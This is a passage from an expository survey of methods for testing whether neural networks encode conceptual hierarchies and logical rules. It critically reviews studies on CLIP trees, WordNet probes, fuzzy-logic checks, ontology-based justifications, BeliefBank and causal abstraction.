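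They prefer this tree to WordNet's because WordNet groups things by meaning rather than appearance. In WordNet, a bird is closer to a cat than to a plane, but in photographs birds and planes both appear against the sky. To name a parent, they look up the earliest WordNet ancestor shared by all the classes below it, which in their example is "mammal" for cat and dog. This fails where the network has grouped classes by a shared property. WordNet has no suitable ancestor for pencils and wires, which are both cylindrical, or for fish and boats, which are both found in water.

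Their program also avoids committing itself at the first branch. It multiplies the probabilities along the path to each class k:

p(k) = p(first branch) × p(second branch) × …

Suppose the program gives "animal" 0.55 and "vehicle" 0.45, then splits the animal share evenly between cat and dog but gives car 0.95 of the vehicle share. Choosing the branch with the higher value at each step leads to cat or dog. Multiplying the values along each path gives cat and dog 0.275 each and car 0.43, so the answer is car.

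Wan and colleagues compared several trees on collections with 10, 100 and 200 classes:

| Classes | Ordinary network | Tree from weights | The same tree after extra training | WordNet's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (CIFAR-10) | 95.0% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| 100 | 75.9% | 61.9% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| 200 | 64.1% | 45.5% | 64.2% | 60.3% |

The extra training rewards the network for correct decisions at the branches, so the results after it show that a network can adapt to a hierarchy, not that it had already learned one. Without this training, the tree loses 14 points on 100 classes but less than one point on CIFAR-10. A tree can still fail on ten classes, as ResNet-50's score of 0.46 shows, but a high score on so few classes is weak evidence that the hierarchy is good.

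Wan and colleagues test more directly whether a parent represents a general category. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they used the branch that separates animals from vehicles to sort pictures from 71 new classes, such as turtles. It put 74.8% of the pictures on the correct side. The ordinary network was correct for 66.1%, where a turtle counted as correct if the network classified it as any of the six animals. Keser and colleagues propose testing CLIP's trees on new concepts too, but have not yet done so.

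### Adding parents to the prompt

For their own check, Keser and colleagues named the parents in the CIFAR-10 tree twice, once from WordNet and once by asking GPT-4. They then added each class's whole chain of parents to its prompt, as in "animal, pet, cat", and matched photographs directly with the ten longer prompts. They reasoned that if CLIP had learned the same hierarchy, the added words should fit the pictures and do little harm to the matching.

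| Version of CLIP | No parents | WordNet's parents | GPT-4's parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Accuracy fell by at least a third in every case. CLIP mostly misclassified the classes that had technical terms among their parents, such as "non-mammalian vertebrate". Keser and colleagues conclude that CLIP's knowledge is inconsistent with these parts of the hierarchy or does not include them.

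The prompts could also be responsible. Few captions on the web contain "non-mammalian vertebrate", so the phrase may move the prompt's vector away from every photograph, regardless of what CLIP has learned about frogs.

Even a correct, familiar parent can cause errors. Suppose the vector of a two-word prompt such as "animal, cat" is the average of the two words' vectors. With the numbers used earlier, "animal, cat" is at (3.7, 1.4) and "animal, dog" is at (3.2, 1.9). A photograph at (3.4, 1.5) is closer to "dog" than to "cat", but closer to "animal, cat" than to "animal, dog". Adding "animal" to both prompts therefore changes the classification from dog to cat, even though cats and dogs are both animals.

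Keser and colleagues do not report a run with shuffled parents, which would help separate these explanations. If shuffled prompts such as "vehicle, craft, cat" lowered accuracy no more than the real parents do, the drop would reflect the form of the prompts. If the real parents did much better, CLIP would have learned at least part of the hierarchy, despite the overall drop. They also do not report a run that replaces the technical terms with everyday ones, such as "animal" for "non-mammalian vertebrate", which would show how much the wording matters.

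The paper does report a condition with parent classes from CLIP's own extracted tree, and states that these caused no change. However, the accuracies it gives for this condition (0.67, 0.85 and 0.92) are identical to those from sorting photographs with the tree, which is a different procedure, so they can't serve as a control for the prompts.

Keser and colleagues call their results initial. They chose the settings and measured accuracy on the same data, without cross-validation, so the best scores may be somewhat too high.

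### Rebuilding WordNet from a probe

Networks trained only on text don't classify photographs, so researchers compare their hierarchies with WordNet directly. Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021), in *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, did this for nine networks, all now old. They trained a probe with one hidden layer to judge whether one concept is a direct or indirect hypernym of another, then assembled its judgements into a tree.

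Each training example began with three concepts: a hyponym such as poodle, one of its hypernyms such as dog, and a concept from an unrelated part of WordNet. Three concepts form six ordered pairs, and only one of these correctly matches a hyponym to its hypernym. The researchers gave that pair five times the weight of each false one and excluded the test concepts from training. When random vectors replaced the network's, the probe was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

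With real vectors, the probe's F1 scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.84, but a probe could reach such scores without learning the direction of the relation. A probe that accepts related concepts in either order would accept both poodle–dog and dog–poodle, and reject the four pairs that include the unrelated concept. If true and false pairs have equal total weight, as Aspillaga and colleagues describe, its F1 would be 0.91, higher than that of any network they tested. If all six pairs counted equally, its F1 would be 0.67, and reaching the real scores would require some information about direction. The test with random vectors can't rule out a probe that ignores direction, because those vectors contain no information about which concepts are related.

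To build the tree, the researchers ran the probe on all 2,070 ordered pairs of 46 concepts it had not seen. This is harder than the pair test because nearly all the pairs are false. If 150 are true, a probe that accepts 82% of the true pairs and 18% of the false ones will accept 123 true pairs and 346 false ones.

A program then chose one parent for every concept except the root, looking for the tree with the smallest total distance between parents and children. It used two measures of distance. One was 1 minus the probe's confidence, and the other favoured pairs with many relatives in common. For example, dog and animal are both hypernyms of poodle, but dog is the better direct parent because it shares more ancestors with poodle.

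To compare the result with WordNet, they used tree edit distance, which counts the concepts that one would have to insert, delete or rename to turn one tree into the other. The scores below average the two measures:

| Network | F1 on pairs | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.77 | 59 |
| GloVe | 0.79 | 58 |
| GPT-2 | 0.79 | 55 |
| RoBERTa | 0.82 | 55 |
| ELMo | 0.83 | 53 |
| BERT | 0.82 | 49 |

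BERT's tree was the closest to WordNet's, but it was still 49 edits away, which is a lot for 46 concepts. Moving one misplaced concept takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion, so this distance is equivalent to moving about half of the concepts. Aspillaga and colleagues say the trees capture the main categories but miss the finer relations.

They give no score for a random or trivial tree, and a trivial one might do better than BERT's. One such tree has the right root and the other 45 concepts directly below it. To correct it, each intermediate category must be deleted and reinserted above its members, which again takes two edits per category. If 24 or fewer of the concepts are intermediate categories, the trivial tree needs at most 48 edits, assuming each edit counts as one and sibling order doesn't matter. The ranking of the networks may still be informative, but the distances alone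 don't show that any network has recovered much of the hierarchy.

It is also hard to tell how much of a rebuilt tree comes from the network. The probe learned from WordNet what counts as a hypernym. Cao and colleagues point out that its training pairs included indirect links as well as direct ones, so it could have learned transitivity from the examples. WordNet influences CLIP's tree only through the names that ConceptNet suggests for its parents.

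Aspillaga and colleagues add that probes based on linear transformations failed to recover WordNet's structure, and infer that networks don't encode meaning linearly. Limisiewicz and Mareček's 2021 results cast doubt on this inference, because their linear probe did recover distances and depths in WordNet from BERT, at least for words in the same sentence. The failure may therefore be due more to the type of linear probe than to the networks.

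BERT did much better on artefacts (average F1 of 0.82) and animals (0.79) than on taxonomic groups such as genera (0.48), for which GPT-2 averaged only 0.30. Close relations, such as chihuahua and dog, were also easier than distant ones, such as chihuahua and entity. An overall score against WordNet therefore depends heavily on how many obscure or very abstract concepts the test contains.

### An order based on shared attributes

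Xiong derives the hierarchy from what things are like, without clustering them. The idea comes from formal concept analysis, a mathematical method that starts with a table of things and their attributes. One concept is below another if it has all the other's attributes. Here is a small table, with "no" under "can fly" for bird because some birds can't:

| | Lays eggs | Has feathers | Can fly |
|---|---|---|---|
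| bird | yes | yes | no |
| robin | yes | yes | yes |
| penguin | yes | yes | no |
| salmon | yes | no | no |

Robin has every attribute of bird, so the table yields IsA(robin, bird). But robin also has every attribute of penguin, so the table makes it a kind of penguin. It also makes bird, robin and penguin kinds of salmon, because salmon's only attribute is laying eggs. If we add the attribute "swims", which is true of penguin and salmon, robin is no longer a kind of either, but penguin remains a kind of salmon until we add "has scales". The order depends on the list of attributes, much as the names in CLIP's tree depend on the list of candidates.

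The method arranges concepts in a lattice, an order in which any two concepts have a join, the most specific concept above both, and a meet, the most general concept below both. Xiong proves that attributes read off a network's vectors form a lattice, but the proof applies to any filled-in table. Random directions would also produce a lattice, just as random points produce a tree, so the evidence has to come from comparing the lattice with a reference.

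For that comparison, Xiong took concepts from five parts of WordNet. GPT-4o proposed the attributes and filled in the table, and Xiong treated its answers as correct. The table for animals has 734,200 cells. Using some of the concepts as training data, Xiong found the direction for each attribute that best separates concepts with the attribute from those without it. The cut-off is halfway between the two groups' averages. If feathered animals average 2.0 along a direction and the others average 0.4, an animal counts as feathered if its value is at least 1.2.

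To decide whether A is a kind of B, Xiong calculates

Inclusion(A, B) = Σ φ(bₘ) σ(aₘ) / Σ φ(bₘ)

Here aₘ and bₘ are the strengths of attribute m in A and B, after scaling each concept's vector of strengths to length 1. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) measures how strongly A has the attribute, and φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ) gives more weight to attributes that are strong in B. Suppose the only attributes are feathers and flight, with strengths (1, 0) for bird and (0.6, 0.8) for robin. Inclusion is 0.66 for robin in bird and 0.61 for bird in robin, so the formula correctly places robin under bird. A cosine can't give this direction because it is the same both ways.

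Xiong tested three networks with seven or eight billion weights. The results for Llama 3.1, as F1 scores, were as follows:

| Part of WordNet | Concepts | Attributes | Table recovered | Order recovered | Order, simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
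| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The simpler method uses average vectors instead of the separating directions. Random baselines scored at most 0.50 on both tasks. Xiong states that the full method scored higher than the simpler one in every case, but for plants the Mistral network scored 0.571 with the full method and 0.605 with the simpler one.

The scores for the table measure how well Llama's vectors predict GPT-4o's answers, including its mistakes. The scores for the order are better evidence, because the reference is WordNet and the directions were not trained on its IsA links. But GPT-4o chose the attributes, so Llama's vectors did not produce the order unaided. It would help to know how well GPT-4o's table reproduces WordNet's order without Llama's vectors. If the table alone scored 0.80 for animals, Llama's 0.77 would be close to the best possible result.

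Xiong also lists the terms that best match the joins and meets of pairs of concepts. For the join of dog and wolf, the list includes "predator", "animal" and "canine", which are reasonable, but also "pet" and "wild". For the meet of horse and zebra, it includes "horse", "pony" and "stallion". No horse is a zebra, so nothing should be below both, and a list of words similar to "horse" would look much the same.

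The formula for the meet may be part of the problem. By Xiong's definition, a meet must have all the attributes of both concepts, so an animal below both horse and zebra in the hierarchy would need a horse's plain coat and a zebra's stripes. But the formula takes the smaller of the two strengths for each attribute. This keeps only the attributes that horse and zebra share, such as hooves, which describe the join.

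## Testing a network against logical rules

An ontology contains rules as well as a hierarchy, and each rule can serve as a test. If every penguin is a bird, a network that detects a penguin in a photograph should also detect a bird. Researchers can run such a test on only the concepts in the rule, without extracting a whole hierarchy. Failures are hard to interpret because the fault may lie in the network, in the tool used to read it, or in the rule, which may have exceptions.

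### Scoring a rule in fuzzy logic

In ordinary logic a statement is either true or false, but a network usually gives a confidence between 0 and 1. Fuzzy logic extends "and", "or" and "implies" to such values. In the version named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, if a is the confidence in the first statement and b the confidence in the second, then

value of "a implies b" = min(1, 1 − a + b)

Suppose that a network gives "penguin" 0.9 and "bird" 0.4 for the same photograph. The value of "penguin implies bird" is then 1 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.5. Two other common versions use max(1 − a, b), named after Kurt Gödel, and 1 − a + ab, called the product version. A researcher could also round both confidences to true or false at 0.5 and use ordinary logic:

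| Penguin | Bird | Łukasiewicz | Gödel | Product | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1 |

The Łukasiewicz value is the easiest to interpret. If every penguin is a bird, the probability that something is a bird can't be lower than the probability that it is a penguin. The value is 1 when the network's confidence in "bird" is at least as high as its confidence in "penguin", and otherwise it is 1 minus the difference. This interpretation assumes that the confidences are calibrated, so that about 90% of the things the network calls penguins with a confidence of 0.9 are penguins.

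A low value doesn't show which of the two confidences is wrong, and the value can be high even when both are wrong. For example, if the photograph in the last row is of a penguin, the network has missed both the penguin and the bird but still satisfies the rule perfectly.

### Body parts without a person

Developers of automated cars would like to check rules such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle", an example from Gesina Schwalbe's doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods* (2022). But a network for finding pedestrians may have an output for "person" and none for "eye". Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, used probes to supply the missing concepts. They did this for two networks that draw boxes around objects in photographs, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, without changing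 either one.

For each of five body parts (eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle), they trained a linear probe on one layer of the network. The probe gives a confidence for every position in the picture. The researchers then scored this rule at every pixel:

body part at this pixel → person at this pixel

A low value means that the probe detected, for example, an arm where the network detected no person, so low values should reveal people the network has missed. The researchers tested this by comparing the low values with the people marked in the photographs. They counted a whole image as faulty if the network had missed at least half the pixels in some 33-by-33 window.

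| | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the rule (Łukasiewicz) | 0.992 | 0.981 |
| Detecting missed pixels (AUC) | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Detecting faulty images (AUC) | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Overlap of the eye probe with real eyes | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Overlap of the wrist probe with real wrists | 0.12 | 0.07 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a stronger alarm than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Overlap is 1 if the probe marks exactly the right pixels.

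The averages in the first row are high mainly because most pixels contain no body part, so the rule holds there whatever the network does. If body parts cover 2% of the pixels and the network fails to detect the person at half of those, the average is still 0.99. The average may be useful for ranking two networks on the same photographs, but it doesn't measure the share of body parts that the network handles correctly.

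Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that a single rule can uncover a substantial share of a network's errors. Their evidence is good for single pixels but weaker for whole images. They report that 27.7% of the images were faulty but don't say for which network. If the figure is for Mask R-CNN, an alarm that flagged every image would have an F1 score of 0.43, compared with 0.47 for their best version. The alarm for EfficientDet can be set so that at least 95% of its warnings are correct, but it may then catch only about a tenth of the faulty images.

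Fuzzy values helped mostly when the alarm threshold had not been tuned. At the default threshold of 0.5, switching from rounded values to fuzzy Łukasiewicz values raised EfficientDet's F1 for faulty images from 0.42 to 0.56. When each method used its best threshold, their F1 scores were practically equal, at about 0.75.

The researchers also tested the rule "a person has a body part", which should reveal boxes around people who aren't there. For Mask R-CNN, the AUC was about 0.93, but the best F1 was about 0.25. Only 1.6% of the boxes were false, so even a low false-alarm rate produced more false alarms than correct ones.

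A broken rule is not always the network's fault. The wrist probe was poor, and enlarging the probes' coarse maps to the size of the photograph made body parts extend past the edges of the people they belonged to. When Schwalbe and colleagues inspected the worst-scoring images, some faults were clearly the network's. For example, EfficientDet had missed people because their faces were slightly hidden. In other images, the features of people seemed to be confused with those of animals and puppets. If the leg probe responds to a dog's leg and the network correctly reports no person, the rule is broken even though the network's answer is right. Telling these failures apart requires looking at the photograph.

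### Learning a rule from examples

Inductive logic programming can find rules that the researcher has not written in advance. A program receives positive and negative examples described in logical terms, and searches for rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2020), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, used this method to describe three image networks they had trained to tell normal faces from faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places.

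They trained probes to locate the eyes, nose and mouth, and turned the locations into triples such as top_of(nose, mouth). A rule-learning program called Aleph then received 100 images labelled with the network's own answers. The researchers had picked those about which the network was least certain, to show where it drew the line. For the network VGG16, Aleph found this rule:

An image is a face if it contains a nose above a mouth, and something else above the nose.

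The rule gave the same answer as VGG16 on 99.6% of 1,998 test images. Fidelity for the other two networks was 99.05% and 99.75%.

These figures do not establish that the rules describe the networks, because each network also classified more than 99% of the images correctly. Any rule that classifies faces correctly would agree with such a network on more than 99% of the images, however the network reaches its answers. Showing that a rule describes the network rather than the faces requires images that the network misclassifies or on which two plausible rules disagree.

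Aleph's results contain such a disagreement. Its rule for another network, AlexNet, requires something above and to the left of the nose. A face whose only eye is on the right would satisfy VGG16's rule but break AlexNet's. Showing such faces to both networks would test whether the rules reflect a real difference between the networks or are just two of the many descriptions that fit ordinary faces.

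Low fidelity would also be ambiguous, because the probes might have misplaced the parts or the network might rely on something outside the list of concepts, such as the shading around the eyes. Rabold and colleagues suggest starting with a much larger list, since this kind of program is good at discarding irrelevant concepts.

Finzel, Saranti and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Explanations for Conceptual Validation of Graph Neural Networks*, propose comparing learned rules with the rules people expect, and do this for symmetrical and asymmetrical arrangements of shapes. However, they simulated the scores meant to show which parts of a figure matter to the network, so their experiment tests the procedure and not a trained network.

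### Justifying an answer from an ontology

With a complete ontology, a program can combine several rules into an argument for the network's answer. In 2021, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, tried this on schematic drawings of trains. They trained three networks, each to recognise one type of train, and each was about 99% accurate. The networks learned only from the labels "type A", "type B" and "type C". The ontology explains these types in terms of the wagons. For type B, two of its axioms are:

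- TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain or LongFreightTrain
- LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain and FreightTrain

The method then has three steps:

1. For each concept in the ontology, train a small probe, which they call a mapping network, to predict from the main network's internal state whether the concept applies to the picture.
2. Run a new picture through the main network and record which concepts the probes report.
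3. Have a reasoning program find a smallest set of axioms and reported concepts from which the network's answer follows.

For one picture that the network classified as type B, the probes identified the train as a long train and a freight train, but not a passenger train. The justification is that the train is long and carries freight, long trains that carry freight are long freight trains, and long freight trains are type B.

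De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite generated justifications for 1,000 pictures of each type. They counted a justification as correct if every concept in it had been read correctly:

| Network for | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| type A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| type B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| type C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

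There is good evidence that the networks had learned some of the concepts. The probes generally did best on concepts that matter for the network's type of train. In all three networks, they failed to detect wagons with an open roof, which matter for none of the types, so the probes weren't simply learning any concept they were trained to detect. Some concepts were also easy to locate. A probe reading just two numbers from the type A network's internal state identified trains whose wagons are all empty with 99.4% accuracy.

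The rules that connect the concepts come from the ontology rather than the network. Suppose the type B network recognises its trains by some visual shortcut and never combines "long" with "freight". The reasoning program will still produce the same justification, as long as the network's answer is right and the probes read both concepts correctly. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge this, and describe their justifications as plausible accounts that need not match how the network reaches its answer.

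One of their own results shows that detecting a concept in a network does not prove that the concept matters. A probe could detect long trains in the type C network, although length itself is not part of the definition of type C. The researchers attribute this to the training pictures, in which most type C trains happened to be long.

When the method produces a wrong justification or none, comparing the probes' outputs with the picture helps locate the fault. If a probe detected a freight train that isn't there, either the probe is poor or the network's state doesn't represent freight trains clearly. If every output was correct but no justification followed, the researchers probably left out a concept required for the argument.

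### Relations supplied by a commonsense graph

The train ontology was written for its task, so its rules were known to be true of the pictures. A large commonsense database is less work to use, but it can be unclear where a relation came from. In *Towards Understanding Deep Representations in CNN* (2024), Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo looked for relations in ResNet-152, an image network they adapted to photographs of 40 human activities and to CIFAR-10.

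The researchers first labelled the network's filters, groups of neurons that each detect one pattern anywhere in a picture. A filter got the label "wheel" if it was most active where people had marked wheels. For every picture and every class, they took the ten most important concepts and looked up all pairs in the CommonSense Knowledge Graph (CSKG), which merges ConceptNet, WordNet and five other sources. Each direct link between two concepts became a candidate relation.

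To check a candidate relation such as PartOf(wheel, bicycle), the researchers used photographs from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have described how the objects in each picture are related. They concluded that the network had probably learned the relation if, more than once, the filters for both concepts were among the ten most active for a photograph showing it.

| | Candidates for whole classes | Confirmed | Candidates for single pictures | Confirmed |
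|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 activities | 339 | 8% | 2,495 | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 137 | 2% | 2,176 | 3% |

For a photograph of someone riding a bike, "a wheel is part of a bicycle" was the only candidate to pass.

This method identifies a pair of concepts from the network's activity and takes the relation between them from the graph. Two active filters show that the network detected a wheel and a bicycle. They would be just as active if the wheel were lying next to the bicycle, and they can't show which is part of which. If CSKG had listed the pair under AtLocation, a photograph with that description would have confirmed that relation equally well. Visual Genome is one of the seven sources of CSKG, so the check isn't fully independent of the list of candidates.

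A fairer test would compare photographs in which the wheel belongs to the bicycle with photographs in which a bicycle stands beside a car's wheel. If some part of the network's state reliably distinguished the two sets, that would be evidence that the network had learned the PartOf relation itself.

A candidate can fail because of the vocabulary or the labelling of the filters, as well as the network, so the low percentages don't show that the network lacks relations. CSKG and Visual Genome often use different names for the same thing. For the activities, exact name matching found only 7 relations for whole classes that were in both, while looser matching found 51. Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo say that deeper investigation is needed before anyone can conclude how well the network has learned these relations.

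### Finding the cheapest set of answers to change

Rules can also test a network's answers directly, which removes the probe as a possible source of error. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked Macaw, a question-answering network, thousands of yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants. They stored each answer with the network's confidence and checked the answers against 2,612 constraints taken from ConceptNet and WordNet. Of these, 1,836 are implications, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". The other 776 are mutual exclusions between two categories, such as bird and fish, with one constraint for each direction.

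A constraint applies only if the network accepts its condition. Consistency is the share of applicable constraints whose conclusion the network also accepts:

consistency = 1 − (constraints violated / constraints that apply)

To resolve the clashes, a program looks for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty. Each changed answer adds a penalty equal to the network's confidence in the original answer, and each violated constraint adds a penalty equal to its weight. This is a weighted maximum satisfiability problem, or MaxSAT, for which efficient programs exist.

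In one of the paper's examples, Macaw said that a pine is a tree, a plant and a vertebrate. With invented confidences of 0.9 for tree, 0.9 for plant and 0.6 for vertebrate, and a weight of 1 for every constraint, the options are:

| Change | Cost of changed answers | Constraints still violated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | plants aren't vertebrates, and the reverse | 2.0 |
| a pine is not a vertebrate | 0.6 | none | 0.6 |
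| a pine is not a plant | 0.9 | trees are plants | 1.9 |
| a pine is neither a plant nor a tree | 1.8 | none | 1.8 |

The program rejects "vertebrate", as it did in the experiment. The answer "a pine is a tree" supports "a pine is a plant", so the outcome depends on the whole set of answers, not just on which of two is less certain.

Kassner and colleagues also tried reminding the network of its earlier answers. Asked whether a swallow has gills, Macaw said yes. When the question included its own earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish, it said no. After all the questions, the results were as follows:

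| | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| with random reminders about the same animal or plant | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| with the most relevant reminders | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| with constraint solving | 85.8 | 96.0 |

The 72.5% consistency in the first row is weak evidence that Macaw's answers followed the rules. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. A program that answered yes to everything would satisfy all the implications and violate all the exclusions, for a consistency of about 70% if every constraint applied equally often. A program that always answered no would do even better, since no constraint would ever apply.

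The last row describes a system made of Macaw, the constraints and the solver. Macaw's weights never changed, so Macaw on its own would make the same mistake if asked about the pine again. Some of the gain in F1 also comes from how the data was labelled. People labelled a set of basic facts by hand, and Kassner and colleagues derived other labels by applying the same constraints that the solver later used. Making the answers obey those constraints therefore tends to bring them closer to the labels.

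The reminders give better evidence about the network itself. To make use of "a swallow is not a fish", Macaw had to connect being a fish with having gills. Reminders about other animals and plants had no significant effect, so extra text alone doesn't explain the effect of the relevant ones. One of the failures also fits this explanation. After the false reminder "a poodle is not a mammal", Macaw stopped classifying a poodle as a dog, which is a valid inference from a false premise. But it may instead have been reacting to the word "not", and one example isn't enough to tell.

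If two answers violate a constraint that holds in the case at hand, at least one of them is wrong, but the solver can reject the correct one. Macaw correctly denied that a rat is a cat. But the constraints also included weak backward rules, such as that anything with a tail is a dog, a cat or one of the other animals listed. Several of these rules applied because rats have tails and catch mice. Their combined weight was too high, so the solver overrode Macaw's correct answer and decided that a rat is a cat.

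Macaw dates from 2021, and current chatbots may not share its tendency to answer yes. The test would work on them too, because it needs only a model's answers and a confidence for each.

### Swapping states to test a causal model

Causal abstraction tests whether a network reaches its answers by following the rule, which none of the methods so far shows. It treats the rule as a small causal model whose variables must correspond to parts of the network. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern set out the definitions in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted them to concepts spread over many neurons.

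Suppose the hypothesis is that a network answers questions about gills by first working out what kind of animal it is dealing with:

animal → category → answer

The model assigns robin to the category bird and salmon to fish, and answers yes only for fish. The test then takes these steps:

1. Choose a base question about one animal and a source question about another.
2. In the causal model, replace the base animal's category with the source animal's, and work out the answer.
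3. Run the network on both questions. Copy the part of its state that supposedly holds the category from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the network gives the answer that the model predicts.

| Base question | Source animal | Normal answer | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a robin have gills? | salmon | no | yes |
| Does a robin have gills? | sparrow | no | no |
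| Does a robin have a red breast? | salmon | yes | yes |

For the last row, we extend the model so that breast colour depends on the animal itself rather than its category. This row would reveal whether a swap had turned the robin into a salmon altogether, which earlier editing experiments did not rule out.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. It needs a baseline, because in two of the three rows the predicted answer is the one the network normally gives. Accuracy would be 67% here even if the swaps had no effect, so the swaps that should change the answer are the most informative.

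Finding where the network represents the category is hard. Researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function φ that turns the network's state into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the category. They apply φ to both states, swap those numbers, and apply the inverse of φ to get a state from which the network can continue. In distributed alignment search, the most common method, φ is a rotation trained so that the network's output after the swap matches the model's prediction as often as possible.

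If the test fails, the network may follow a procedure other than the causal model. It may also follow the causal model but represent the category at another layer, or in a form that no rotation can isolate. A failure is therefore evidence against the causal model, the layer and the type of map taken together.

### When the map does the work

A success can also be misleading, because the map itself is trained. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, if the map can be any invertible function, every network fits every algorithm that gives the same answers.

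The main assumptions explain why. First, different inputs must lead to different internal states, so the state retains all the information in the input. A flexible enough map can then calculate "bird" or "fish" from the state, even if the network never does. Second, every answer must be produced by some state, so after the swap the map can return a state that leads to the predicted answer. The reasoning then happens in the map, much as a large probe can memorise random labels.

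Experiments confirmed that this can happen. One task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With flexible maps, untrained language networks with random weights reached 100% accuracy on the swaps. The smallest networks in the Pythia family, which can't do the task even after training, also fitted the algorithm.

Researchers could allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, to which Sutter and colleagues agree their proof doesn't apply. But restricting maps to linear ones assumes that networks encode concepts linearly, and there is growing evidence that they encode some concepts in other ways. A researcher must therefore choose between a simple map that could miss a concept and a flexible one that could make the network appear to encode a concept it doesn't, and the theory of causal abstraction has no rule for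 how flexible the map should be.

In their experiments, simpler maps were enough to fit the algorithm perfectly as training progressed. This suggests a more practical safeguard, which is to run the same type of map on the trained network and on an untrained copy. The comparison would show how much of the fit is due to learning, just as random vectors do for probes. If both fit equally well, the result is not evidence of what the network has learned.

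Even simple maps can mislead, however. In Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, the problem comes from joining two directions that have nothing to do with each other in the network. Here is their thought experiment with invented numbers. A network's state has two numbers, one for the gender of the subject and one for whether it is singular or plural. The network writes "are" if the second number is positive and "is" otherwise, and never uses the first:

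- "The man next to the counter": (−3, −1), so "is"
- "The woman next to the counter": (3, −1), so "is"

The absurd hypothesis that women require a plural verb can also pass this test. Suppose the map treats the sum of the two numbers as a single feature, which is −4 for the man and 2 for the woman. To give the man's sentence the woman's value, we add 3 to both numbers, which moves its state along the diagonal to (0, 2). The network then writes "are", as the hypothesis predicts. The first number indicated the woman and the second changed the verb, but only the map connected them.

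*Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search finds such features in real language networks, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The paper concludes that high accuracy on the swaps is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful.

In a similar dispute in 2024, Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can work through a normally inactive part of the state, and Wu and colleagues replied that using such a part isn't in itself a fault. That reply is less helpful against parasite features, because the network normally uses the direction that changes the verb, but the wrong concept controls it.

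In the example, an ordinary run shows that the hypothesis about gender is wrong, because the network writes "is" after "the woman" and the hypothesis predicts "are". If the researcher had tested only "the man" and "the women", with states (−3, −1) and (3, 1), gender and number would always have gone together, and the hypothesis would have predicted every normal answer correctly. It would also have passed the swap, which adds 4 to both of the man's numbers and gives (1, 3), a state that produces "are". Adding "the woman" and "the men" to the test sentences would show whether gender or number determines the verb. Testing a commonsense relation calls for the same precaution, such as including whales, which live in water but have no gills.

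## Errors and exceptions in the symbolic reference

When a network's answer conflicts with WordNet or ConceptNet, the usual scoring counts the answer as an error, which is fair only if the reference is right. Both databases contain false entries and gaps, and people don't always follow WordNet's logic when they sort things into categories. Some true statements, such as "birds fly", also have exceptions.

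### Car seats, chairs and furniture

If every car seat is a chair and every chair is furniture, then every car seat is furniture. In *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, Hampton (1982) tested whether people accept such conclusions. He gave 20 students a list of 80 objects, 16 for each of five kinds, such as chairs, beds and lamps. The students judged whether each object belonged to its kind, and then whether each object and each kind was furniture.

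All 20 students agreed that chairs are furniture, but ten of them said that a car seat is a chair and not furniture. Across all the objects, 22% of the judgements were inconsistent in this way, counting only cases in which the student had accepted the kind as furniture. A second experiment with 22 students, eight broad categories and 121 objects gave 21%. When Hampton asked about the kinds again at the end of this experiment, the counterexamples had not changed the students' minds.

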